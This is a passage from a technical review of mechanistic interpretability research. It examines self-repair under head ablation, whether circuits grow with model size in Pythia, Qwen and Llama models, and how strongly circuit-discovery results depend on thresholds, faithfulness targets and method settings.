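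In each model, they zeroed the heads that copy the correct name, starting with those that had the largest direct effects. They then compared the models at the point where the ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct effect, which is about 11% of the total logit difference in the smallest model and 12% in the largest. The table shows where the 0.5 logits went, with approximate figures calculated from the paper's results.

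| Change in logit difference | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Less suppression of the correct name | +0.37 | +0.05 |
| Other components and final normalization | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| Net change | +0.05 | −0.38 |

Self-repair became much weaker as model size increased. The smallest model recovered slightly more than it had lost, while the largest recovered only about a quarter of its loss. One reason is that the smallest model initially suppresses the correct name more, by about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it can recover more by reducing that suppression.

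Backup heads also compensated less in the larger models. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect, the other attention heads in Pythia-410M made up for about 80% of what was still missing after the release of suppression, but those in Pythia-12B made up for only about 9%. Most of this decline happened between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Selected backup heads still protected the answer at every size.

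The authors suggest that smaller models favour the correct name too strongly in their middle layers and then correct for this with suppression. In four of the models, they found that suppression broadly followed the size of this excess during training. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since they observed the training without changing it.

The results come from zeroing heads, which could exaggerate repair, but Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also found repair when they only reduced the precision of the heads' weights. In Pythia-410M, deliberately coarse rounding of ten heads' weights removed 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Net repair also declined with size in Meta's OPT models. Other tasks may behave differently, especially if they involve less suppression, but on IOI, patching heads probably hides less of their importance in large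 models than in small ones.

### Whether a testbed could show these failures

Adding components that do nothing would give a testbed as many candidates as a large model, but whether this makes the true circuit harder to find depends on how the researcher adds them. In a compiled transformer, an unused head can write zeros on every input. Patching it changes nothing and its score is exactly zero, so even a million such heads would not make the search harder. In an SIIT model, an unused head can write different values on different inputs as long as they do not affect the answer, so a gradient estimate of its effect can be wrong. A wide SIIT model with a small circuit would show how the number of false candidates that score above the true ones grows, though nobody seems to have published such a test.

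Components that do nothing cannot produce redundancy, but a researcher could design redundancy into the program. Two heads could compute the same variable, and a later MLP could use whichever copy is available. The researcher could then use SIIT to train a transformer to keep its answer when an intervention replaces one head's output and to change it when the intervention replaces both. Scoring each head separately would give zero for both, as with A and B, even in a two-layer model. A designed circuit could also include a head that suppresses the answer and stops suppressing it when an earlier head fails.

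Existing testbeds are mostly poor tests of whether a method can find backup components. SIIT trains components outside the circuit to have no effect, so a method gains little on these models by looking for backups there. Most testbeds also lack layer normalization, which causes part of the repair, although one layer with normalization would be enough to show this effect.

Choosing how much redundancy to build into a testbed is harder. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads in a language model can do the same job, and that later heads do it only if earlier ones have not. For instance, the backup heads in the IOI circuit do the name copying themselves on some ordinary text. A testbed that does only one task lacks this source of overlap. The overlap may also depend on the job, since induction heads do not seem to have backups. Even small naturally trained models contain this kind of redundancy,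 and researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small.

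## Whether circuits get larger in larger models

A circuit's size can mean the number of components or edges in it, or the share they make up of the whole model. As models grow, the count can rise while the share falls. For example, a circuit of 1,000 edges is 3.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small, while a circuit of 5,000 edges is 0.3% of those in Llama-3-8B.

The number of edges in a circuit matters more than their share of the model's edges to someone who wants to understand the circuit, because they have to account for every edge. The share shows how much of the model they can ignore. A falling share does not mean that the circuit has become simpler, because the total number of edges in a model rises roughly with the square of the number of heads. If one model has twice as many heads as another and its circuit has twice as many edges, the circuit's share is about half as large.

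### Circuits that keep 80% of performance

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, measured circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used IOI, Greater-Than and two other tasks that small models can do. In subject-verb agreement, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". In the pronoun task, it should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".

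They scored the edges with integrated gradients and used a binary search to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this at checkpoints throughout training and averaged the number of heads and MLP layers in the circuits. The correlation between this average and model size was 0.90 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.60 for pronouns.

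These correlations come from only the six Pythia sizes in this range. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for Greater-Than does. All four correlations are positive, but they are not independent because they come from the same models.

Small models also have fewer components that a circuit could include. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLP layers in total, while Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. The search may have added to the difference in circuit size, because it started with a range from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. With separate query, key and value inputs, 5% is about 180 edges in Pythia-70M and 80,000 in Pythia-2.8B. If the search never went past this range, it would have kept the smallest model's circuits artificially small.

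The larger circuits seemed to use the same algorithm as the smaller ones. In models from 160 million parameters up, Tigges and colleagues found the same three steps for IOI. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention away from it, and the last group copies the correct name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, the researchers compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with that of ablating every head that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. The models differed slightly. For example, Pythia-160M lacked one type of repetition-detecting head.

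This suggests that larger models mostly use more components for the same steps. Circuit size also changed considerably as individual models were trained, even while the algorithm stayed the same, so it is a poor measure of an algorithm's complexity. Tigges and colleagues caution that trends may differ for harder tasks, which can be solved by a wider range of algorithms.

### Converting shares to counts

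Bayat Makou and colleagues report that circuits become sparser as Pythia models grow. They tested a form of induction with random words. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. They used ACDC to extract 15 circuits from each of five models. The table converts their average shares into approximate counts.

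| Model | Heads | Edges in the model | Share in the circuit | Edges in the circuit | Circuit edges per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 | 8.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 9.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,546 | 9.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 911 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,256 | 5.9 |

(The edge totals are lower than the formula in the previous section would give, mainly because they count one input per head instead of three.)

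From the smallest model to the largest, the number of edges in the circuit rises by a factor of 5.5, while their share of all edges falls by a factor of 11. The number of circuit edges follows the number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. Pythia-1B, for example, has more parameters than Pythia-160M but fewer heads and a smaller circuit. Every model has between about 6 and 10 circuit edges per head, so the falling share mostly reflects the rapid growth in the total number of edges.

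Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger model's circuit has 36% fewer edges. The difference may come from the threshold, which Bayat Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model. The threshold for Pythia-1.4B was one step looser, and they found that one step changes circuit size by a factor of two to three.

Two pairs of models do share a threshold. Pythia-1B's circuit has 2.2 times as many edges as Pythia-70M's, and Pythia-1.4B's has 1.6 times as many as Pythia-160M's. In both pairs the larger model has 2.7 times as many heads. The second comparison is more reliable because Pythia-70M often fails the task. The larger models' circuits also matched their full models less closely, with nearly twice the KL divergence, so requiring equal accuracy would probably have increased the difference in circuit size. On this task, circuits seem to have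 more edges in larger models, but the number of edges grows more slowly than the number of heads.

The number of edges in a circuit also depends on the prompts. Pythia-1.4B's circuits contained 3.2% of its edges for the rarest words in the main experiment and 2.5% for the most common words, a difference of more than 500 edges with the same model, task and threshold.

In larger models, more of a circuit's edges seem to be interchangeable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from different samples of similarly common words, two circuits from Pythia-70M shared 79% of their combined edges. Two from Pythia-1.4B shared only 38%, although a circuit extracted from one group of words usually worked on the others. A larger circuit may therefore reflect more possible routes through the model, of which ACDC happens to pick some.

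### Induction in a few heads

Counting only heads gives a different result. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in models ranging from 124 million parameters to OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for each token. Each test sequence contained a random token A followed by a random token B and ended with a second A, so the model should predict B. Xu selected the heads that attended from the second A to B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would, then set their outputs to zero.

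| Model | Heads | Induction heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 144 | 3–6 | 2–4% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE, 1B active | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that the induction circuit grows more slowly than the number of heads. But the number of heads varies only threefold across these models, and the model with the most heads also has the most induction heads. None of the one-billion-parameter models has as many heads as Pythia-410M, so the results provide little evidence about models with thousands of heads. The count of induction heads also depends on the cut-off. Pythia-1B's count rises from 3 to 11 when the cut-off drops from 50 times uniform attention to 10 times.

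These counts also cover only the last step of induction. Earlier heads, which attend to the previous token, supply the information that induction heads use to find B. Xu ablated eight of these earlier heads in Pythia-1B, all separate from the three induction heads, and accuracy fell to zero. A circuit with both steps would therefore have at least 11 heads.

Accuracy on these sequences was very low even before ablation. OLMo 1B predicted B correctly in 20 of 2,000 cases (1%), and ablating its three induction heads left one correct answer. Pythia-1B started at 4%, and ablating random heads in the layers of its 11-head circuit gave accuracies from below 1% to 36% across nine different sets. Small changes in which heads remain can evidently change accuracy a lot.

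Circuit size can vary even between models of the same size. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on the same task with different random seeds. In one model, the task depended on four heads in the first layer, while another seemed to use four heads in the first layer and four more in the last two layers. If the random seed alone can double the number of heads, a twofold difference between one small model and one large model is weak evidence that model size is the cause.

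### Two earlier results on large models

By 2024, researchers had found small circuits in much larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) studied multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B and identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that drive the model's choice of letter. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes this evidence as mixed. The standard techniques worked on Chinchilla, but the researchers only partly understood what the components were computing.

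Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. In Code Llama-13B, they found circuits that matched the full model's performance with more than 99.96% of the edges removed. The model has 40 layers of 40 heads and about 3.9 million edges, so these circuits had at most about 1,550 edges. ACDC kept more edges than that in Pythia-410M, although the tasks and methods differ. Results like these show that a large model can have a small circuit, but they don't show how circuit size changes between models.

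### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh argues that how concentrated a circuit is depends more on the type of attention than on model size. Standard multi-head attention gives each head its own query, key and value, while grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one key and one value. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads per layer but four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

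The study compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance.

| Model | Heads | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
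| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall column uses facts that all three models in a family know. The entry for Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain because the paper's table gives one ablation while its text gives both one and eight. This matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck. If one ablation is enough at every size, the bottleneck moves as models get larger but stays the same size.

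The number of ablations needed to break a behaviour also reflects the circuit's redundancy more than its size. If 20 heads form a chain in which each depends on the previous head's output, removing one head breaks the behaviour, but disabling a pair of redundant heads takes two ablations.

Even by this measure, the Pythia results show no consistent growth. The count for induction rises from 22 to 28 between the two larger models, but as a share of all heads it falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. The count for IOI is highest in the smallest model. For factual recall, when each model is tested only on facts it recalls correctly, the count falls from 135 to 36 to 4 as model size increases. The 135 heads are nearly all of the heads in Pythia-160M and probably don't form a circuit. Much of factual recall takes place in MLP layers, which this test left intact.

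The difference between the two families is large, but attention type is only one possible cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training procedures, and says isolating the effect of attention type would require matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The factual recall prompts also differed, because the Qwen models received questions and the Pythia models received sentences to complete.

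Part of the difference may arise because groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share a value, so removing that value affects every head in the group. In Qwen2.5-7B, one ablation disables seven heads. The five highest-scoring heads for IOI belong to a single group in each Qwen model, so the list in effect contains the same ablation five times. If the induction test worked the same way, its six ablations disabled up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. By that count, Qwen's induction circuit may be no more concentrated than Pythia's.

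Some ablations may also have damaged the model in general. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same first-layer group is the most important for IOI and for factual recall. The two tasks have little in common, so later layers probably need this group's output for almost everything. As a control, Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers and found no damage, but that does not rule out general damage from ablating the first-layer group.

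A better control is to measure the model's average loss on ordinary text, as Xu did in one of the 51-million-parameter models. Ablating the four heads that mattered for the task raised the loss only from 1.71 to 1.82, which suggests that they form a task circuit. Ablating all 16 heads in the first layer raised it to 3.96, which suggests that the ablation broke the model. Without this measurement, the IOI and factual recall results for the two larger Qwen models could reflect either a task circuit or a broken model. A broken model is a less likely explanation for the induction results, since Qwen2.5-1.5B's strongest induction heads are mostly in layers 14 to 20, well after the first layer.

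Xu's results also show that a model with standard attention can have a concentrated induction circuit. Three heads accounted for 94% of Pythia-1B's accuracy, whereas Venkatesh needed 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B. But the measures differ. Xu counted correct answers, which were rare to begin with, while Venkatesh measured the loss over all sequences, which can stay low even when the correct token is not the model's first choice.

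### Large circuits from a poor search

A circuit can look large because the method ranks edges badly and must include thousands of irrelevant ones before it reaches those that matter. Wu and Barez show this happening when researchers look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They started from the standard approach, which scores edges on that prompt with integrated gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

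Ordinary faithfulness is unstable on single prompts. The full model and the fully ablated model can have nearly the same score, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. They therefore used a modified score, which with the earlier notation is

1 − min( |m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(∅)|, 1 )

The score is always between 0 and 1, and it penalizes a circuit for overshooting the full model just as it does for falling short. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the fully ablated one has −1, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.6 has an ordinary faithfulness of 1.15 but a modified score of 0.85.

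To find better circuits, Wu and Barez used a simple form of trial and error:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score all edges separately on the original prompt and on each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the chosen size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the one with the best modified score.

On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best circuit in a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored an average of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. The standard approach needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the model, to do as well. In Llama-3-8B, a circuit with 5,000 edges scored 0.4, which the standard approach did not reach even with 300,000. Someone using only the standard approach would conclude that the computation involves a large part of the model.

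The procedure picks circuits by the same score it reports, which inflates the results somewhat. But the best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 on astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck alone cannot explain a score of 0.6. The more important limitation is that each circuit explains one answer. A circuit for a whole task has to work on many prompts and may need more edges.

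Circuits may still be larger in larger models. With 5,000 edges, the circuits recovered less of the eight-billion-parameter model's behaviour than of the smaller model's, so the larger model may need more edges for the same score. Or ten attempts may be too few to find a good circuit among four times as many candidates. Testing more paraphrases on both models would help distinguish these explanations.

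Both Llama models use grouped-query attention, but this evidently did not make their circuits easy to find with the standard method. The same kind of failure occurs in GPT-2 small, which is much smaller and does not use grouped-query attention. On IOI, the 1,000-edge circuits that the standard method found for single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a single circuit based on the whole dataset. In one case, the circuit found from the original prompt failed, but small circuits found from its paraphrases worked.

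Taking more steps along the integrated gradients path did not solve the problem. Wu and Barez instead blame noise in the gradients and scoring each edge without considering how it combines with others. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, which may be why the failure is less obvious in studies of a whole task.

### Large circuits from a poor choice of parts

The choice of what to count can have an even larger effect. An MLP layer first computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Some studies of neuron circuits treated the individual numbers in that result as the components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead used the neuron activations.

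For example, suppose a behaviour depends on a single neuron. A circuit made of neurons needs only one component, but a circuit made of the numbers neurons output may need thousands in Llama-3.1-8B, where each neuron writes a vector of 4,096 mostly nonzero numbers to the stream. In Pythia-70M, whose stream has 512 numbers, it would need at most 512. The measured circuit could therefore be eight times larger in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the behaviour depends on one neuron in both models.

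Arora, Wu and colleagues compared circuits of neuron activations with circuits of output numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, including harder cases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They scored components on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. The circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output numbers.

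They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the normalization factors and attention weights as constants. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons also removed nearly all of the behaviour, so the model had few backups elsewhere in its MLP layers.

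The 200 neurons are a tiny fraction of the model's neurons, especially since the same neuron at two token positions counts as two. But because the candidates are all MLP neurons, the test leaves the attention heads intact. The 200 neurons are the MLP part of a circuit, so their number cannot be compared directly with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

Before this work, researchers usually built small circuits in large models from features learned by sparse autoencoders, because they assumed that ordinary neurons were too entangled to give small circuits. The new circuits, made of neurons, were about as small as those made of learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues report further support for this result from Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters, for which Google has released sparse autoencoders. These results compare types of component within each model, so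 they do not show how circuit size depends on model size.

It does show that a circuit in an eight-billion-parameter model can be large mostly because of the method used to find it. Changing the components and the scoring rule made the circuit more than 100 times smaller, a much bigger change than the 5.5-fold growth across the Pythia models on the copying task. Comparing circuit sizes across models is only meaningful if the components, scoring rule and required faithfulness stay the same, and even then the method may get worse as the model grows.

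### Whether a testbed could separate the two causes

Researchers could also use the wide SIIT models proposed in the previous section to test whether a method exaggerates circuit growth, because the true circuit stays the same as the model gets larger. They could train models with 4, 16 and 64 heads per layer to implement the same program. If the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of performance grew with model size, the cause would have to be the method or unintended contributions from the extra heads. Ablating all the extra heads together would test whether they contribute.

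The existing InterpBench models are not suited to this comparison because the program differs from model to model, and model size varies with it. They also would not show the effect of choosing the wrong parts of an MLP layer, because SIIT assigns roles only to whole MLP layers. Compiled transformers might not show this effect either, because their variables do not overlap in the residual stream and a circuit made of output numbers can be small.

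A testbed cannot show whether larger language models use more components for the same task, because the researcher, rather than training, determines how many components take part in a testbed. Answering that question requires naturally trained models of several sizes. Training several models of each size with different random seeds would also help show how much circuit size varies by chance.

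## How much results depend on thresholds and other settings

A localization method produces a ranked list of scores, and a researcher has to choose a cutoff. How much the choice matters depends on how quickly the scores fall down the list.

### Score lists with and without a gap

The table shows the start of two invented lists, each covering 1,000 edges.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
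| List with a gap | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Gradual list | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.125 |

In the first list, every edge from the fifth onwards scores 0.0001, so any threshold between 0.0001 and 0.70 gives the same four-edge circuit. In the second list, the edge at rank r scores 1/r. A threshold of 0.25 keeps four edges, 0.125 keeps eight and 0.0625 keeps 16, so halving the threshold doubles the number of edges.

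Setting a faithfulness target instead of a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the edges' effects simply add up. In the first list, the top four edges supply 97% of the total effect, so targets of 80%, 90% and 95% all give the same circuit. In the gradual list, a circuit needs 106 edges to reach 70%, 224 to reach 80% and 473 to reach 90%.

A gradual list also makes results vary from run to run. If each score can be wrong by 10% and the threshold is 0.12, the first list still gives the same four edges. In the second, the eighth edge (0.125) could fall below the threshold and the ninth (0.111) could rise above it, so two runs on the same model could select different edges.

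### Which kind of list models produce

Testbeds tend to have a gap between the true effects of the circuit and those of the rest of the model. As described earlier, a wide range of thresholds separates the two in InterpBench's IOI model, while no threshold does so in GPT-2 small. An accurate method would find the gap in a testbed, although a method's errors could place some estimates inside it.

Naturally trained models look more like the gradual list. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried ACDC thresholds a factor of 2.5 apart on Pythia models, and circuit size changed two- to threefold per step, as mentioned earlier. The gradual list would give about the same change.

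Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give a different kind of distribution for GPT-2 small. They extracted 330 circuits for Greater-Than while varying the prompts and the method's settings, and counted how often each edge appeared:

- 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one circuit.
- 231 appeared in at least 10% of circuits.
- 94 appeared in at least 30%.
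- 7 appeared in more than 80%.

The circuits therefore all leave out the same part of the model, almost 99% of it, but the number of edges falls steadily as the required level of agreement rises.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, while with gradient estimates the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Even with exact effects, an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean. The edges ranked 20th and 21st in the gradual list differ by only 5%, so 100 prompts would not be enough to rank them reliably.

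### A comparison that depends on the faithfulness target

The choice of target can decide which of two models appears to have the smaller circuit. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small on another billion tokens in two ways. The standard version learned to predict text, while the adversarially trained version also had to predict it after an attack slightly shifted the token embeddings in a direction chosen to make prediction harder. Both versions still answered more than 99% of IOI prompts correctly.

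Elimadi scored the edges with integrated gradients and measured faithfulness at a series of circuit sizes.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit, with 512 edges against the adversarially trained model's 1,000. At 80% and 85%, both models need 1,000 edges. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 and the adversarially trained one still needs 1,000. At 95%, they need 16,000 and 2,000.

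The differences in faithfulness behind these counts are small. With 1,000 edges, the two models differ by only 4 percentage points, but the 90% target falls between their scores. The standard model's faithfulness also barely rises from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, so raising the target from 87% to 91% makes its circuit eight times as large.

Each count is the smallest tested circuit size that reaches the target, but faithfulness can fall as more edges are added. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but only 0.92 with 4,000. If faithfulness also had to stay above 0.95 at every larger size, this model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

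The advantage at high targets held for all six adversarially trained versions that Elimadi tested and for another pair of models trained on different text. The reversal at 70% was less consistent. One adversarially trained version tied with the standard model, and in the pair trained on different text, the adversarially trained model had the smaller circuit even at 70%. Elimadi regards only circuits above 85% as faithful, but other researchers use lower targets, such as the 80% in Tigges and colleagues' study of Pythia.

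All of these models have the same architecture and number of parameters. A comparison of circuit sizes can therefore depend on the target even between models of the same size, and even when they are as small as GPT-2 small.

### Changing the method's settings

Méloux and colleagues also varied how the method combines scores across prompts, which values replace the removed ones, and how it estimates the effect of a patch. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared edges. For each model and task, they compared the circuit from each setting with a median circuit.

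The table gives some of their results for GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them trained to follow instructions. We calculated the number of shared edges from the circuit sizes and overlaps.

| Model and task | Setting tested | Edges in median circuit | Edges with tested setting | Shared edges | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (instruction-trained), Greater-Than | Median over prompts, altered-prompt values | 28 | 10 | 3 | 0.086 |
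| Llama (instruction-trained), Greater-Than | Sum over prompts, altered-prompt values | 28 | 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Llama (base), IOI | Gradients at the two end points only | 7 | 448 | 7 | 0.016 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Median over prompts, altered-prompt values | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Integrated gradients on activations | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.042 |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | Integrated gradients on activations | 1 | 21 | 0 | 0.000 |

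The overlap of 0.086 comes from changing two settings at once. When removed values are replaced with averages, taking the median of scores over prompts gives a 28-edge circuit that matches the one from summing them. Summing scores but replacing removed values with those from an altered prompt gives 16 edges, all among the original 28. Making both changes gives a 10-edge circuit that shares only three edges with the original. Yet the 10-edge and 28-edge circuits disagree with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 20% and 19%.

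Overlap can also be low simply because two circuits differ in size. The lowest Llama overlap in the table, 0.016, is between a seven-edge circuit and a 448-edge circuit that contains all seven edges. These settings differ more in how many edges they include than in which edges they rank as most important.

The overlap of 0.086 does not show that the larger model is more sensitive, because some of the GPT-2 overlaps are even lower. The models do differ in which settings affect them. For IOI in GPT-2 small, switching from a sum to a median changed nothing, but changing how the method integrated gradients produced a circuit that shared only one edge with the median circuit.

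How strongly the prompts are altered also affects the results. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small, varying the amount from 0.01 to 5. Overlap between circuits was least consistent at around 0.2. They point out that changing the amount of noise changes the question being tested, since different components may respond to small and large disturbances.

### Different circuits that do the same job

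A method can return different circuits because a model can contain several that work. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and later layers need only one of them. If ACDC tests A first, removing it makes no difference, so ACDC drops it. Removing B would now break the behaviour, so ACDC keeps B. With slightly different prompts, removing A might change the output just enough to exceed the threshold. ACDC would then keep A and could drop B.

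Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for this by running ACDC three times for each model and group of words on their copying task, with newly sampled words each time. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. They then tested each circuit on the words from another run. Across the five models, the circuits averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on the words from their own run, so they were interchangeable in practice.

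They also grouped words by their frequency in the training text. ACDC selected some edges for only one group, but adding these to the edges shared by all groups improved accuracy on the other groups almost as much as on the group they were selected for. This suggests the edges were less specialized than ACDC's selection implied. Without the shared edges, they gave 0% accuracy.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to follow two rules, copying a token from the prompt when given one cue and answering from a memorized table when given another. In the six models whose two rules depended on separate components, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average and worked on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

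Even very small networks can have many valid circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which Méloux's group listed every candidate explanation for small multi-layer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions. Several circuits reproduced a network's output without error, and the number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

Existing semi-synthetic testbeds are poorly suited to showing this, because the strictness loss removes alternative routes. The testbed proposed earlier, with two redundant heads, would have several correct circuits. Grading would have to accept any of them, because grading against a single answer key would count other working circuits as partly wrong.

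Interchangeable circuits don't prove that a model contains several complete mechanisms, because ACDC might be choosing arbitrarily among a few redundant edges around a common core. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that distinguishing between these two explanations would require ablating several of the circuits together.

### How the test treats the rest of the model

Edge-level tests of a circuit keep only the selected edges, while source-level tests keep every outgoing edge of the circuit's components.

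A source-level test can restore much of the model. If we count one input per head, a first-layer head has 46 outgoing edges in Pythia-70M and 392 in Pythia-1.4B. If ACDC selects one edge from the larger model's head, the source-level test also keeps the other 391. A first-layer head in the smallest testbed has seven outgoing edges, so the source-level and edge-level tests can disagree much less there.

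The inflation of up to 85 percentage points mentioned at the start comes from an incomplete circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested only the edges that ACDC had selected for all four groups of words and for a mixed control group. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges scored about 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points.

The increase with model size could be because larger models have more unselected edges for the source-level test to restore, or because their cores are less complete, which leaves more accuracy to regain. The complete ACDC circuits scored 88% to 96% on average in the four larger models, so a source-level test could raise those averages by at most 12 points. A source-level test is much more misleading for a circuit that is missing important edges, because it can make the circuit appear to work.

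Results also depend on which values replace the ones researchers remove. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness scores are sensitive to how researchers perform the ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits by using replacement values from altered prompts. When they tested the circuits the same way, accuracy averaged 42% in Pythia-70M and 88% to 96% in the other models. When they used average values instead, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%. With zeros, it fell close to chance in the larger models.

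A testbed can show this kind of sensitivity, as the effect of zeroing in the bracket-matching model described earlier demonstrates.

### Does sensitivity rise with model size?

The best evidence that it does comes from repeated runs on models of the same family. The table gives the average overlap between the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in different runs on the same group of words.

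| Model | Edges in the model | Overlap, copying | Overlap, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.795 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.589 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.446 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.478 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.385 | 0.59 |

Overlap is highest in the smallest model and lowest in the largest on both tasks. Chance explains only a little of this difference. The smallest model's copying circuits contain 31% of its edges, so two random edge sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.18, compared with 0.01 in Pythia-1.4B.

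Circuit consistency seems to depend more on the number of edges than on the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but an eighth as many edges, and its circuits are more consistent on both tasks. Overlap falls only slightly from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1.4B, which have the same number of edges. A model with more edges probably has more of them close to the threshold, as well as more alternative routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that the number of edges, the models' accuracy and their redundancy vary together, and that five models are too few to separate their effects.

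The choice between methods also seems to matter more in the larger models. When ACDC and integrated gradients circuits were the same size, their overlap fell from 0.60 in Pythia-70M to 0.28 in Pythia-1.4B. The integrated gradients circuit needed 1.5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuit to reach half of the full model's accuracy in the smallest model, and five times as many in the largest.

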